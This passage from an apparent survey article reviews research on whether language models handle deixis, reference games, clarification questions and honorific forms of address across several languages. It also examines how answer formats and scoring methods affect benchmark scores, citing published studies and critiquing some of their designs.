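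GRICE's yes-or-no questions, such as "Does Bob know where the oranges are?", therefore mostly test whether a model can keep track of objects and draw inferences from indirect replies. In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) nevertheless built a deixis task from these questions by searching for deictic words.

Zheng and colleagues found that a small network trained on their dialogues picked the right interpretation of a reply 97.3% of the time, close to people's 98.5%. But it correctly answered only 67.3% of the questions about the dialogues, while people answered 97.5%. These results predate chatbots, but they show that a model can recognize the correct paraphrase among four options and still often fail to use the information.

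Metonymy is even less like deixis. In "The chisel sculpted the masterpiece", the chisel stands for the sculptor. Readers need to know what sculptors use, but not who said the sentence or where. Sravanthi and colleagues wrote 1,100 questions about metonymy and combined the results with those on deixis in a single average, because they consider the two closely related. Doing well on metonymy could therefore raise a model's average even if it can't identify who is speaking.

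### Quoted and reported words

Oğuz and colleagues tested deixis more directly, with 400 questions each on "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". GPT-4o generated the material, and the researchers checked a quarter of it. Each sentence appears in four versions, which vary whether the deictic word is inside quotation marks or in reported speech, and whether the background story makes the right or the wrong answer more plausible.

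For example, Stephen says that his friend Adam usually gets better results than everyone else and often brags about it. He then reports Adam as saying "that I will get good grades". Given the background, Adam seems to be talking about himself, but "I" refers to Stephen. If Stephen instead quotes Adam directly as saying, "I will get good grades", then "I" refers to Adam.

The four models, all from 2024, averaged 99% on "I" outside quotation marks. When "I" was inside quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged above 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 89%. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the story suggested that "I" meant someone other than the person quoted.

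"Here" was much harder. In one item, Lisa is in a café in Denver and recalls a trip to Milwaukee, where Deborah told her that Jennifer "wanted to attend a conference here". By the standard rule, "here" is Denver. Without quotation marks, all four models almost always picked whichever city the story made more likely, much as a reader would interpret "he" in the sentence about John and Bill. The models did better with quotation marks, and DeepSeek-V3 scored above 97% whichever city the story favored. There is no human baseline, so it's unclear how often people would also rely on the story.

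The published scores for "you" and "tomorrow" are doubtful, because the answers to the sample items are reversed. In one item, Albert recalls that last summer Donald mentioned that Carl would have a visa appointment "tomorrow". By the researchers' own rule, the appointment is still to come, but the answer key puts it in the past. In the version where Albert quotes Donald's exact words, the appointment must have been last summer, but the key puts it in the future.

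Oğuz and colleagues report that models nearly always chose the same one of the two answers for "tomorrow", with or without quotation marks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83%. If the researchers scored the answers with the reversed labels, the models' answers placed the appointment in the past. That is correct for the quotations and, going by Anderson's results, acceptable to many people for the reported speech. The study could then be presenting something close to a success as a serious failure. If the labels are reversed only in the samples, the models did get the quotations wrong.

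Turkish speakers can use "I" for the person whose words they are reporting, even without quoting them. *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) tested models on this use of "I" with 156 items, and models including GPT-4o did very poorly. The later English study suggests this may be because models have less Turkish text to learn from, or because the Turkish sentences left out the pronoun, as Turkish speakers often do.

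### This plate or that plate

The hearer has to infer more from "this" and "that" than from "I" or "tomorrow". Both depend on where the speaker is, but neither specifies a distance. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested both words with scenes. In one, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. The reader takes Ava's place. One of the women says, "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", and someone eats it. The reader then has to say which fruit is left: the plate near Ava, the plate near Irie, the plate in the middle, or all of them.

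If "this" is the plate nearest the speaker and "that" is the plate farthest away, two plates should remain, including the middle one. Wang and colleagues compared the models' answers on these questions with those of 40 native speakers of each language, rather than treating those two plates as the only correct answer. The table shows how often people and models gave the expected pair in English, then how often they chose "all of the above".

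| | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava says "this" | 76.5% | 72% | 48% | 62% | 22% | 20% |
| Ava says "that" | 81.5% | 30% | 34% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Irie says "this" | 62.5% | 60% | 48% | 36% | 10% | 0% |
| Irie says "that" | 64% | 30% | 24% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| "All of the above", average | 0.3% | 33% | 39% | 48% | 46% | 80% |

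When Irie said "this", about a third of the English speakers answered as if it meant near Ava, whose place they had taken. Chinese speakers switched viewpoint more easily, and 86% gave the expected answer when the other person said "this". But they were split almost evenly over which end of the table "that" referred to.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand the contrast between near and far. Some of the errors may have other causes. The expected answer requires choosing two options, but the instruction to reply in the form "The answer is: 1, 2, 3, 4" doesn't make it clear that a model may do so. When Ava said "that", Gemini's most common answer, given 48% of the time, was that only the plate near her was left. This would be reasonable if "that" could mean either of the other two plates, because only the near one would then be certain to remain.

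The format can't explain everything, though, because with the same options Claude gave the expected pair 80% of the time when Ava said the equivalent of "that plate of yours", compared with 34% for "that plate". Claude could work out which plates were left once a possessive identified the one that was gone.

The researchers also found no cultural difference between the models' English and Chinese answers, but this was true only of Gemini. When the other person said "this", Claude gave the expected pair 48% of the time in English and never in Chinese. People's answers also differ between the two languages, but in the opposite direction.

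Motion verbs also require a hearer to choose a viewpoint. If Ana texts Ben, "I'm coming on Friday", she is normally travelling to where he will be, so her location alone doesn't give the destination. Anderson thinks "tomorrow" can likewise depend on any viewpoint that is prominent in the conversation. A test item about "come" would need to give both people's locations and ask where Ana will be on Friday.

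### Picking out an object for someone else

Reference games test whether one player can describe an object well enough for another to find it. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) describes a room with two small desks, one red and one yellow, and a large red chair. If a friend mentions "the red one", they probably mean the desk, because they could have just said "the chair" if they meant the chair.

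The rational speech act model gives the same answer. Suppose the friend can name only a colour or a type of furniture. For the red desk, "red" and "desk" each leave two candidates, so the friend says "red" half the time. For the red chair, "red" leaves two candidates and "chair" only one, so the friend says "red" a third of the time. A listener who initially considers the two red objects equally likely should give the desk a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, after hearing "red".

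Jian and Siddharth compared this kind of rational speaker with Llama 3 8B in 2,940 games, each with seven pieces of furniture. They scored over 386,000 descriptions by how likely Llama was to produce each one and how likely the rational speaker was to choose it. Llama generated some of the descriptions, and a program assembled the rest from the objects' features.

The two rankings were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.74 when simple rules decided which descriptions were true of which objects. The correlation between the probabilities themselves was only 0.30. Llama tended to favour full descriptions even when shorter ones would have been enough. Among the descriptions it had generated, rank correlations ran from about −0.25 to 0.50, so it did not reliably choose the most efficient of several good ones. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and the study didn't compare either speaker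 with people.

Newer models that can process images have a similar weakness. According to *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), their descriptions tend to include unnecessary details but often fail to single out the object. For example, a model might mention a chair's colour, size and material but omit the feature that distinguishes it from the chair beside it.

People who play repeatedly with the same partner also develop shared names for things. An odd shape may start as "the one that looks like a man kneeling" and end up as "the kneeler". Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave people and models single rounds from such games with varying amounts of the earlier conversation (*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*). Without relevant context, the models did better than chance but much worse than people.

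Pairs of models also have trouble developing such names. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which players described tangrams, figures made from simple geometric pieces. Pairs of people improved from 77% to 80% accuracy over six rounds. Pairs of models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did not form comparable conventions. Because people gained only three percentage points, the wording of the descriptions is more informative than the accuracy.

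### Asking which one

A listener who can't tell which object a speaker means can ask. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask when they are uncertain. Each model saw three grids of nine coloured squares and a person's description of one grid, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and had to pick the grid described.

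In the first experiment, the model had to choose. The researchers asked it five times and used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as a measure of its confidence. In the second, they told it to ask a question if it was uncertain. These are the results for 481 rounds, on which people had scored 94%:

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it had to choose | 91% | 77% | 53% |
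| Confidence when it had to choose | 99% | 91% | 88% |
| Rounds in which it asked a question | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Accuracy when free to ask but chose a grid | 94% | 73% | 46% |
| Earlier accuracy on the rounds in which it asked | 71% | 78% | – |

GPT-5-mini mostly asked about the rounds it found harder. It had scored only 71% on them when it had to choose, and leaving them out is enough to explain the rise from 91% to 94%. The larger Qwen model asked more often, but about rounds that were no harder for it than the rest. On the full dataset, the rounds it asked about were slightly harder for it, since it had scored 63% on them and 71% overall.

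One of the researchers judged that only 42% of the model's questions addressed the problem. For example, when a person had described the target's middle square as dark purple, the model replied, "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" The researcher answered all 116 questions, rewording the description when a question was too vague. With these answers, the model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%.

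The comparison with people is uneven because the people had played up to 60 rounds with the same partner and could talk back and forth, while the models saw only the opening description.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied a more realistic task with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A person sees a target pattern and tells the model which puzzle pieces to place. The model sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the instruction is incomplete, but the person can't know that.

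The researchers asked the models how likely each piece was to be the intended one and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is higher when the probability is spread over more pieces. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77, equivalent to going from about 4 equally likely pieces to 16. The models' uncertainty therefore reflected how vague the wording was. But when the researchers added similar pieces to the set, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the models' uncertainty hardly changed. Interpreting "that one" depends on whether the words fit more than one of the pieces present, which the models largely failed to take into account.

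The models also rarely asked for clarification. With images, GPT-4.1 asked after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. They often repeated the person's vague description, which gave no sign that anything was wrong. In a separate experiment, 210 people in five groups judged recorded moves, and only one group could see the board. People who read only the models' original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Those who also read a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

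The researchers added the doubt only to moves they knew were wrong, so 36% is what ideal warnings could achieve. When they placed the warnings according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to the warnings but didn't make better decisions.

### What a written question leaves out

People often point or look at something when they say "this" or "that". A written test item has to describe the gesture, as in "Ana points at the left-hand cup and says, 'That one.'" The writer has then already done the hard part of following Ana's finger and deciding that she means the cup and not the table under it. Wang and colleagues use scenes without pointing, but they list as a limitation that the reader has to picture the table from a description.

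Speakers also watch where their listeners look. If Ben's eyes move to the wrong cup, Ana can add "no, the blue one" before he reaches for it. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* applies this idea to training a model that describes objects. A second model estimates where a human listener would look as the description unfolds, and the first model's rewards depend on those estimates. The resulting descriptions were more efficient than those of a model trained only on whether the listener found the object.

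Words can make up for some of what a listener can't see. In the puzzle experiment, people who read a precise description and a well-placed warning spotted errors about as well as people who saw the board. A text-only test can therefore be fair if the text contains what a person in the room would use. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) describes a reference game in which people and models get the same written version, so both are at least under the same disadvantage.

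The 2024 models did best on "I", which they usually assigned to the right person even when the story was misleading. For "here", they followed the story instead of the speaker's location, and for "tomorrow", the reversed answers make it impossible to say how well they did. The tests of "this" and "that" used models from 2025, and the newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, so none shows how the strongest current models would do. Items like the forwarded message would make a cleaner test if each came in several versions that changed only the sender, the place or the day. A model that answered "Tuesday" for a text written on Monday would also have to answer "Friday" for the same text written on Thursday.

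## Can models infer social relationships from the way people address each other?

B can turn down the picnic with "I've got an exam, mate" or "I'm afraid I have an examination, Professor." B can also leave out "mate" and "Professor" and reveal very little about the relationship. Speakers of many other languages don't have that option, because their words for "you" and their verb endings almost always suit some relationships better than others.

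### How languages mark relationships

The simplest system of address is a choice between two pronouns, such as French *tu* and *vous*. Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to virtual assistants, 21 have a two-way choice and eight have more levels. Bangla has three words for "you". Speakers use *apni* for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* for peers or, politely, for someone junior, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children.

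Korean speakers mark their relationship to the listener with verb endings called speech levels. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six, two of which are falling out of use. Speakers also mark respect for the person the sentence is about. According to *Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021), the verb "eat" takes a different stem when the speaker honours the person eating.

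Japanese has a similar division. *J-UniMorph* (2024) explains that speakers choose among polite, respectful and humble forms. The polite ending *-masu* shows politeness to the listener. Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, illustrate respectful and humble forms with sentences about a teacher. A respectful verb honours the teacher as the person acting, such as when the teacher praises a student. A humble verb honours the teacher as the person affected by the action, such as when the speaker visits the teacher.

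Two versions of a Javanese sentence from Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, show both kinds of marking. Each says that Srini eats pecel, a vegetable dish, from a leaf plate:

| | Miss Srini | eats | pecel | its plate | folded leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Mbak Srini | mangan | pecel | ajang-e | pincuk |
| Most refined | Mbak Srini | dhahar | pecel | ambeng-ipun | pincuk |

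The words *dhahar* and *ambeng* show respect for Srini, while the ending *-ipun* is formal towards the listener. Using both gives *krama alus*, one of the four main speech levels of Javanese. A speaker can also show respect without formality, or formality without respect. "Dhahar … ambenge" is respectful about Srini but casual towards the listener (*ngoko alus*), and "nedha … ajangipun" is formal towards the listener without honouring Srini (*krama*). The fourth level, *ngoko*, is casual and doesn't use the respectful words.

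*You're Mr. Lebowski, I'm the Dude* (2014) sorts English terms of address into names, titles and stand-ins such as "dude". Many languages also use kinship terms for people who aren't relatives. A Bangla speaker may call a stranger *bhai* (brother) or *chacha* (uncle), and a Korean speaker may call a friend's mother *eomeoni* (mother).

Researchers can test three skills using forms of address. They can show a model the forms and ask it to infer the relationship, describe the relationship and ask it to choose a form, or give it both and ask whether they fit.

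### Inferring the relationship

*Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how two speakers are related, using 580 English and 567 Korean dialogues from film scripts. For each dialogue, three people familiar with the culture wrote down the relationships it most strongly suggested and marked which of 27 common ones it ruled out. A model's answer counted as correct if it was any relationship the annotators considered highly likely. The table also shows how often models gave a relationship that at least two annotators had ruled out.

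| Model | English: likely | English: ruled out | Korean: likely | Korean: ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.7% | 8.6% | 74.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 11.6% | 64.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 77.6% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | 75.9% | 15.4% | 58.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 67.3% | 10.7% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, not thinking | 62.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% | 44.4% |

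These figures come from one run per dialogue. When the researchers ran GPT-4o five times and took its most common answer, it scored 79% in English and 69% in Korean. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, and people agreed with its grading 92% of the time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that thinking barely helps and report that none of the differences is significant. That is hard to reconcile with o3's ten-point lead over GPT-4o in Korean, which is more than three times the standard error for 567 dialogues. But the two models differ in other ways, so the lead may not come from thinking.

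All the models in the table did better in English, which has no comparable honorific system. Exaone 4.0, a model specialized for Korean that is not in the table, did better in Korean, with 41% against 32%. The Korean and English scores come from different films, so they don't show which language is harder. But the English scores show that models can often work out a relationship from what people talk about, so a good Korean score is weak evidence that a model understands honorifics.

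Kim and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures in each language, and 46% of the Korean ones involved features specific to the language or culture, mostly terms of address and honorifics. In one scene, two people discuss a corpse, and one tells the other to take a closer look. GPT-4o noticed that neither used honorifics, but still decided that they were supervisor and subordinate because one obeyed the other. A Korean subordinate would be expected to use honorifics, so they are more likely to be friends or coworkers. Models also tended to assume that anyone called *eomeoni* ("mother") was the speaker's own mother.

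Models also misinterpreted English speakers' kinship terms. In one example, a man greets a police officer with "Hi Officer" and later says of someone else in the room, "that's my Dad." Three models wrongly inferred that the officer was his father.

### Choosing the form

In the opposite task, the model is given the relationship and has to choose the form of address. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) has 590 items about the three Bangla pronouns and 392 about titles and kinship terms. Each item describes a situation, with details such as the speakers' ages and the setting. For 157 of the pronoun items, the annotators accepted two of the three pronouns, which raises chance level on pronouns to 42.2%. The title and kinship items have four options and one correct answer, so guessing would score about 35% across the whole benchmark.

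Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 12 models, with 81%, followed by GPT-4o with 79%. Llama 3 8B came last with 46%. Corrected for guessing, the best and worst scores are 0.71 and 0.17. Most models were too polite much more often than too familiar. They made more errors when an elder spoke to someone younger and in informal settings, where *tumi* or *tui* often fits better than *apni*.

A speaker who suddenly calls a close friend *apni* may seem cold or angry, so excessive politeness is not always harmless. In Korean too, *Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics* (Cihlar, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tuned for translation used polite forms more than people preferred. Naming the addressee made these models more casual but made older translation systems more polite. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) lists a uniformly formal style among the signs that a Korean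 text was written by a machine.

In Javanese, models were too casual. Farhansyah and colleagues had seven models write two-line conversations for 160 scenarios, such as one between a student, who should use the polite *krama alus*, and a teacher, who may use the casual *ngoko*. The models chose the right speech level for the first speaker 41% to 49% of the time, and for the second speaker 55% to 60%. Telling them when to use each level didn't reliably help. They mostly wrote *ngoko*, so their similar scores may largely reflect how often *ngoko* was the expected answer.

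Both studies attribute these results to the training data. Written Bangla tends to be formal, while most of the available Javanese text is *ngoko*. If this is right, models default to the style most common in their training data rather than following a general preference for politeness.

Some models may not even recognize the forms. Farhansyah and colleagues also had models name the speech level of 4,024 sentences, most of them from a dictionary of Javanese etiquette. GPT-4o got 53.5% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. Always answering *ngoko* would have scored 35%. On a fifth of the data, a program that looked up each word in a list scored 88%, and a small model trained on most of the sentences scored 96%.

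GPT-4o never correctly identified *ngoko alus*, the level that is casual towards the listener but uses respectful words. It labelled 44% of these sentences *krama alus*, which shares the respectful words but not the formal endings. It may have confused respect for someone like Srini with formality towards the listener. Naming a level also requires knowing the terminology, so this result alone doesn't show that GPT-4o would misread the relationship.

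In an older study of Japanese, Sekizawa and Yanaka told GPT-3 models who uses honorifics for whom, then asked them to correct the verb in a sentence. Without examples, text-davinci-003 got only 21% of the simple sentences right. It usually added a polite ending when the answer key required a respectful or humble verb. The instruction to produce a "proper honorific sentence" didn't rule out polite endings, so the model may have misunderstood the task.

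After training on 273 examples, another GPT-3 model scored 99% on simple sentences but only 23% to 45% on more complex ones. It had particular trouble with quotations. If the speaker uses honorifics for Kimura but Takahashi does not, the verb should be plain when the speaker quotes Takahashi as saying, "Kimura is going home." The model used the respectful form, as if the words were the speaker's rather than Takahashi's. Some models make a similar mistake with "I" inside quotation marks.

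*Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test, which covers emails between people in six status relationships. Its abstract reports that models miss cultural nuances but gives no scores.

### Spotting a mismatch

There is less evidence on whether models can tell that a form doesn't suit a relationship. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Japanese Honorifics Based on Contextual Information?*, Sekizawa and Yanaka (2024) had models including GPT-4 judge whether honorifics were acceptable in context. The abstract reports only that models did worse on complicated sentences in a separate conversion task. *Research on Korean Honorific Error Judgment Using Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, by 최지유 (Choi Ji-yu), describes an experiment with over 1,500 items on training a DeepSeek model to find honorific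 errors. Its abstract doesn't establish how accurate the model became.

The clearest figures come from a narrower task in *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants for cars. Language models judged whether the assistant had kept to the Korean speech level its developers had chosen. Their agreement with people was only 0.69, largely because they confused two neighbouring levels, the formal *hapsyo* and the less formal *haeyo*. Adding a simple program that checked the verb endings raised agreement to 0.94. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so even fairly recent models could miss this distinction.

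That check can show which level the assistant used, but not whether that level suits the driver. There is little public Korean material for testing the social question. Shin and colleagues have only three items on social relationships, and the company KT keeps the honorifics tests in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) private.

### When several answers are right

The way people address each other is less closely tied to their relationship than most answer keys suggest, and all three tasks depend on that tie. Kim and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.7 highly likely relationships per Korean dialogue, even though the researchers had dropped dialogues where the annotators' answers didn't overlap at all.

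It can even be unclear whom an honorific is for. In an example from Sekizawa and Yanaka's 2023 paper, a boss asks whether there are any snacks left, and a junior employee uses a humble verb to say they are all gone. The verb honours whoever brought the snacks, which could be the boss or another senior colleague.

People also depart from the usual forms on purpose. Korean parents sometimes use honorifics with toddlers to teach them the forms, and friends may use honorifics as a joke or to show they are offended. *Beyond politeness* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines 50 self-introductions on a Japanese gay dating app, where writers and readers are usually strangers. It argues that writers choose polite and plain forms strategically rather than by a fixed rule. A model that assumed every polite form meant strangers and every plain form meant friends would misread these writers.

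Usage also varies by age and region. The two fading Korean levels may indicate the speaker's generation more than the relationship. Sijan and colleagues accept only the standard colloquial variety of Bangla and warn that speakers of regional varieties such as Sylheti may follow other conventions. Farhansyah and colleagues' Javanese sentences come from a dictionary and etiquette textbooks, so a high score would show that a model has learned the recommended usage, but not necessarily how people talk at home.

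Sijan and colleagues solve part of the problem by allowing two answers. They also checked how six models divided their probability among the pronouns. On items with two acceptable answers, five of the models typically put almost all of it on one pronoun, just as they did on the other items. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognize variation. But the annotators had also named a preferred answer, and a model forced to pick one could put almost all its probability on the better pronoun even if it would rate both as acceptable.

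### Changing only the honorific

A model can also get the right answer without using the honorific. If a Korean speaker calls someone "Professor", the title shows the difference in rank whatever the verb ending is. A person's job or a stereotype can also suggest the answer, as when a model assumes that the man in an office is the boss. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) describes a way to look for such habits in Hindi and Bengali by having models write about 10,000 fictitious people per language with varied social characteristics.

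The translation study *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) switched familiar forms to polite ones and vice versa, and removed examples containing giveaways such as "sir", "officer", "mom" and "dude". It tested whether translations stayed consistent, but the same method would work for testing whether models infer relationships. *The Honorific Effect* (2024) also varied the form of address, using 14 Japanese forms with the same physics question. GPT-3.5's answers varied in length, which suggests that it responded to the form but not that it understood the relationship.

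A controlled pair of test items in Korean could have Minji ask Suyeon where she is going while they wait for a lift. In one version she says "Eodi ga?", and in the other "Eodi gayo?", which differs only in the polite ending *-yo*. The question for the model is whether they are more likely to be close friends of the same age or adults who have just met. The expected answer is "friends" for the first version and "just met" for the second. A model that doesn't use the ending will give the same answer to both, so it will get 50% of the items right but none of the pairs.

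A fairer test would ask how likely each relationship is, because the context may favour one so strongly that the ending shouldn't change the answer. Suppose a model gives "friends" a probability of 0.90 after *ga* and 0.30 after *gayo*. The odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so the ending changes them by a factor of 21. By Bayes' rule, this factor stays the same in another context if the ending is equally informative there. If the story already suggests friendship, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.82, and the odds would still differ by a factor of about 21. Researchers could then compare the model's factor with that of native speakers of different ages and regions, without declaring one answer correct.

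Two more versions would help rule out shortcuts. One would leave out Minji's question to show what the model assumes from the story alone. The other would change the names or genders but keep the ending, and the answer should stay roughly the same.

The four Javanese sentences about Srini allow a stricter test, with separate questions about the speaker's relationship to Srini and to the listener. Changing *mangan … ajange* to *dhahar … ambenge* should mainly affect the answer about Srini, while changing *ambenge* to *ambengipun* should mainly affect the answer about the listener. None of the studies here reports results for pairs like these, or a separate human score on the same items. The models with published accuracies date from 2025 or earlier.

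## Does the score depend on the answer format?

Researchers make two decisions that can each change a model's score without any change in the model. The first is what to ask. They can offer the model four interpretations of B's reply about the exam, or give it one interpretation and ask whether it follows. The second is what counts as the model choosing an answer, which on a paper multiple-choice test is just the box the student ticked.

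### Ways to read an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and have a program pick out the letter. This works with any model and allows the model to reason first. But a model that answers in an unexpected form can lose marks even when its answer is correct.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing probabilities. They list the options in the prompt, each with its own letter, and look at how likely the model is to produce each letter next:

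choice = the letter *l* with the highest P(*l* | prompt)

Every question then gets a valid answer, but the model has no chance to reason before giving it.

A third method leaves the list out of the prompt and measures how likely the model is to continue with the full text of each option. Suppose an option *o* consists of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *wₙ*, and *c* is the prompt with the story and the question. Researchers use at least three scores:

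total = log P(*o* | *c*) = Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *c*, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)

average = total / *n*

corrected = log P(*o* | *c*) − log P(*o* | *c*₀)

Here *c*₀ is the prompt without the story and the question. The total tends to favour short options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The average adjusts for length, and the corrected score adjusts for phrases that are common in any context, such as "In a cup" in the questions that Askari and colleagues gave to small models.

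These scores can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model produces the following natural logarithms after the picnic exchange:

| Option | Tokens | Total | Average | Total without the story | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B is not coming" | 4 | −6 | −1.5 | −9 | 3 |
| "B is telling A about B's timetable" | 8 | −8 | −1.0 | −10 | 2 |

Under each scoring method, the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The first option, which is the key, has the highest total, but the literal distractor has the highest average. The key also has the highest corrected score, because the story makes it about 20 times as likely (e³) and the distractor only about 7 times as likely (e²). However, the corrected score also depends on how likely each option is without the story. If the distractor's total without the story had been −13, the distractor would have had the highest corrected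 score.

Finally, a model can answer in its own words, and people or another model can grade the answer, as GPT-4.1 did for Yu and colleagues. Without options, the model can't find the answer by elimination, but the score depends on the grader's judgement and on how well the model writes.

### When the methods disagree

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, compared these methods on the items Hu and colleagues used, including the one about the latte. They also tried two others. In one, the model rated each option from 1 to 5, and the option's score was the average rating weighted by probability, Σ *r* × P(*r*). In the other, a program turned the prompt and the options into lists of numbers representing their meaning and picked the option most similar to the prompt.

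The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5-XL. Comparing letters worked best for three of them. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free text worked best, and even scoring the full options beat comparing letters. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by phenomenon, so a researcher could have concluded that the model was better at irony than at metaphor, or the reverse, depending on the method. Ratings offered no clear benefit, even though the researchers reported only the best of several rating scales for each model.

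The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this choice lets researchers overstate their results, even unintentionally, and suggest choosing an analysis before running the test.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) examines a related problem, which is that asking a model about a sentence tests both what it has learned about language and whether it can report it. For example, researchers can test subject-verb agreement by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is", or by asking it which word is most likely to come next. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

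They gave three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series four tasks:

1. Predict the last word of a sentence.
2. Choose the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
3. Judge whether a single sentence is good English.
4. Choose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

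Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking the model. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance on single sentences also did better when they were shown both sentences together. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying knowledge. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion.

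None of their tasks tested pragmatics. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models, using 6,000 sentences containing words such as "good" and "warm", which can suggest "not excellent" and "not hot". This time, asking the models almost always produced the pragmatic answer more often than comparing probabilities did. The two measures correlated weakly at best, with coefficients from −0.15 to 0.27.

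Both measures in this study have a built-in bias. The direct one compares the probability of "The movie is not excellent" with that of "The movie is excellent". The pragmatic sentence always has an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability. In the other, the models had to choose between the two sentences, and the pragmatic one was always option 1. Several Qwen2 models came close to a perfect score and, unlike people, showed no difference between word pairs. A model that answered "1" every time would produce the same pattern. Hu and Levy had avoided this problem by showing each pair in both orders.

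Some results persist when the scoring method changes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models leaned towards popular wrong answers both when the researchers compared letters and when they scored the full options.

Researchers can no longer choose between measuring token probabilities and scoring written answers for many commercial models. OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Tests of the leading models therefore mostly rely on written answers, but the format of the question can still affect the score, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Kou and colleagues offered three options instead of yes and no.

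### The order of the options

A model may also prefer a particular letter or position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, is asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. With heat listed first, the model correctly answered A. The researchers then rotated the options to put electrical, solar and light first in turn, and the model still answered A every time. In those three versions, it gave heat a probability of between 0.32 and 0.44 and gave the rest to whichever option came first. A test that used only the original order would have marked the model's answer correct.

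To measure this, the researchers ask each question once per rotation, so that every option appears once in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes:

flip rate = questions with a changed choice / all questions

The radiator question counts as a flip, because A stands for a different answer each time. A model that always chooses heat doesn't flip, and its answers land once on each letter. Only questions that flip can therefore make some letters more common than others in the model's answers. If *f* is the share of all answers that falls on each letter, and *g* is the same share among the questions that flip, then

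SD(*f*) = flip rate × SD(*g*)

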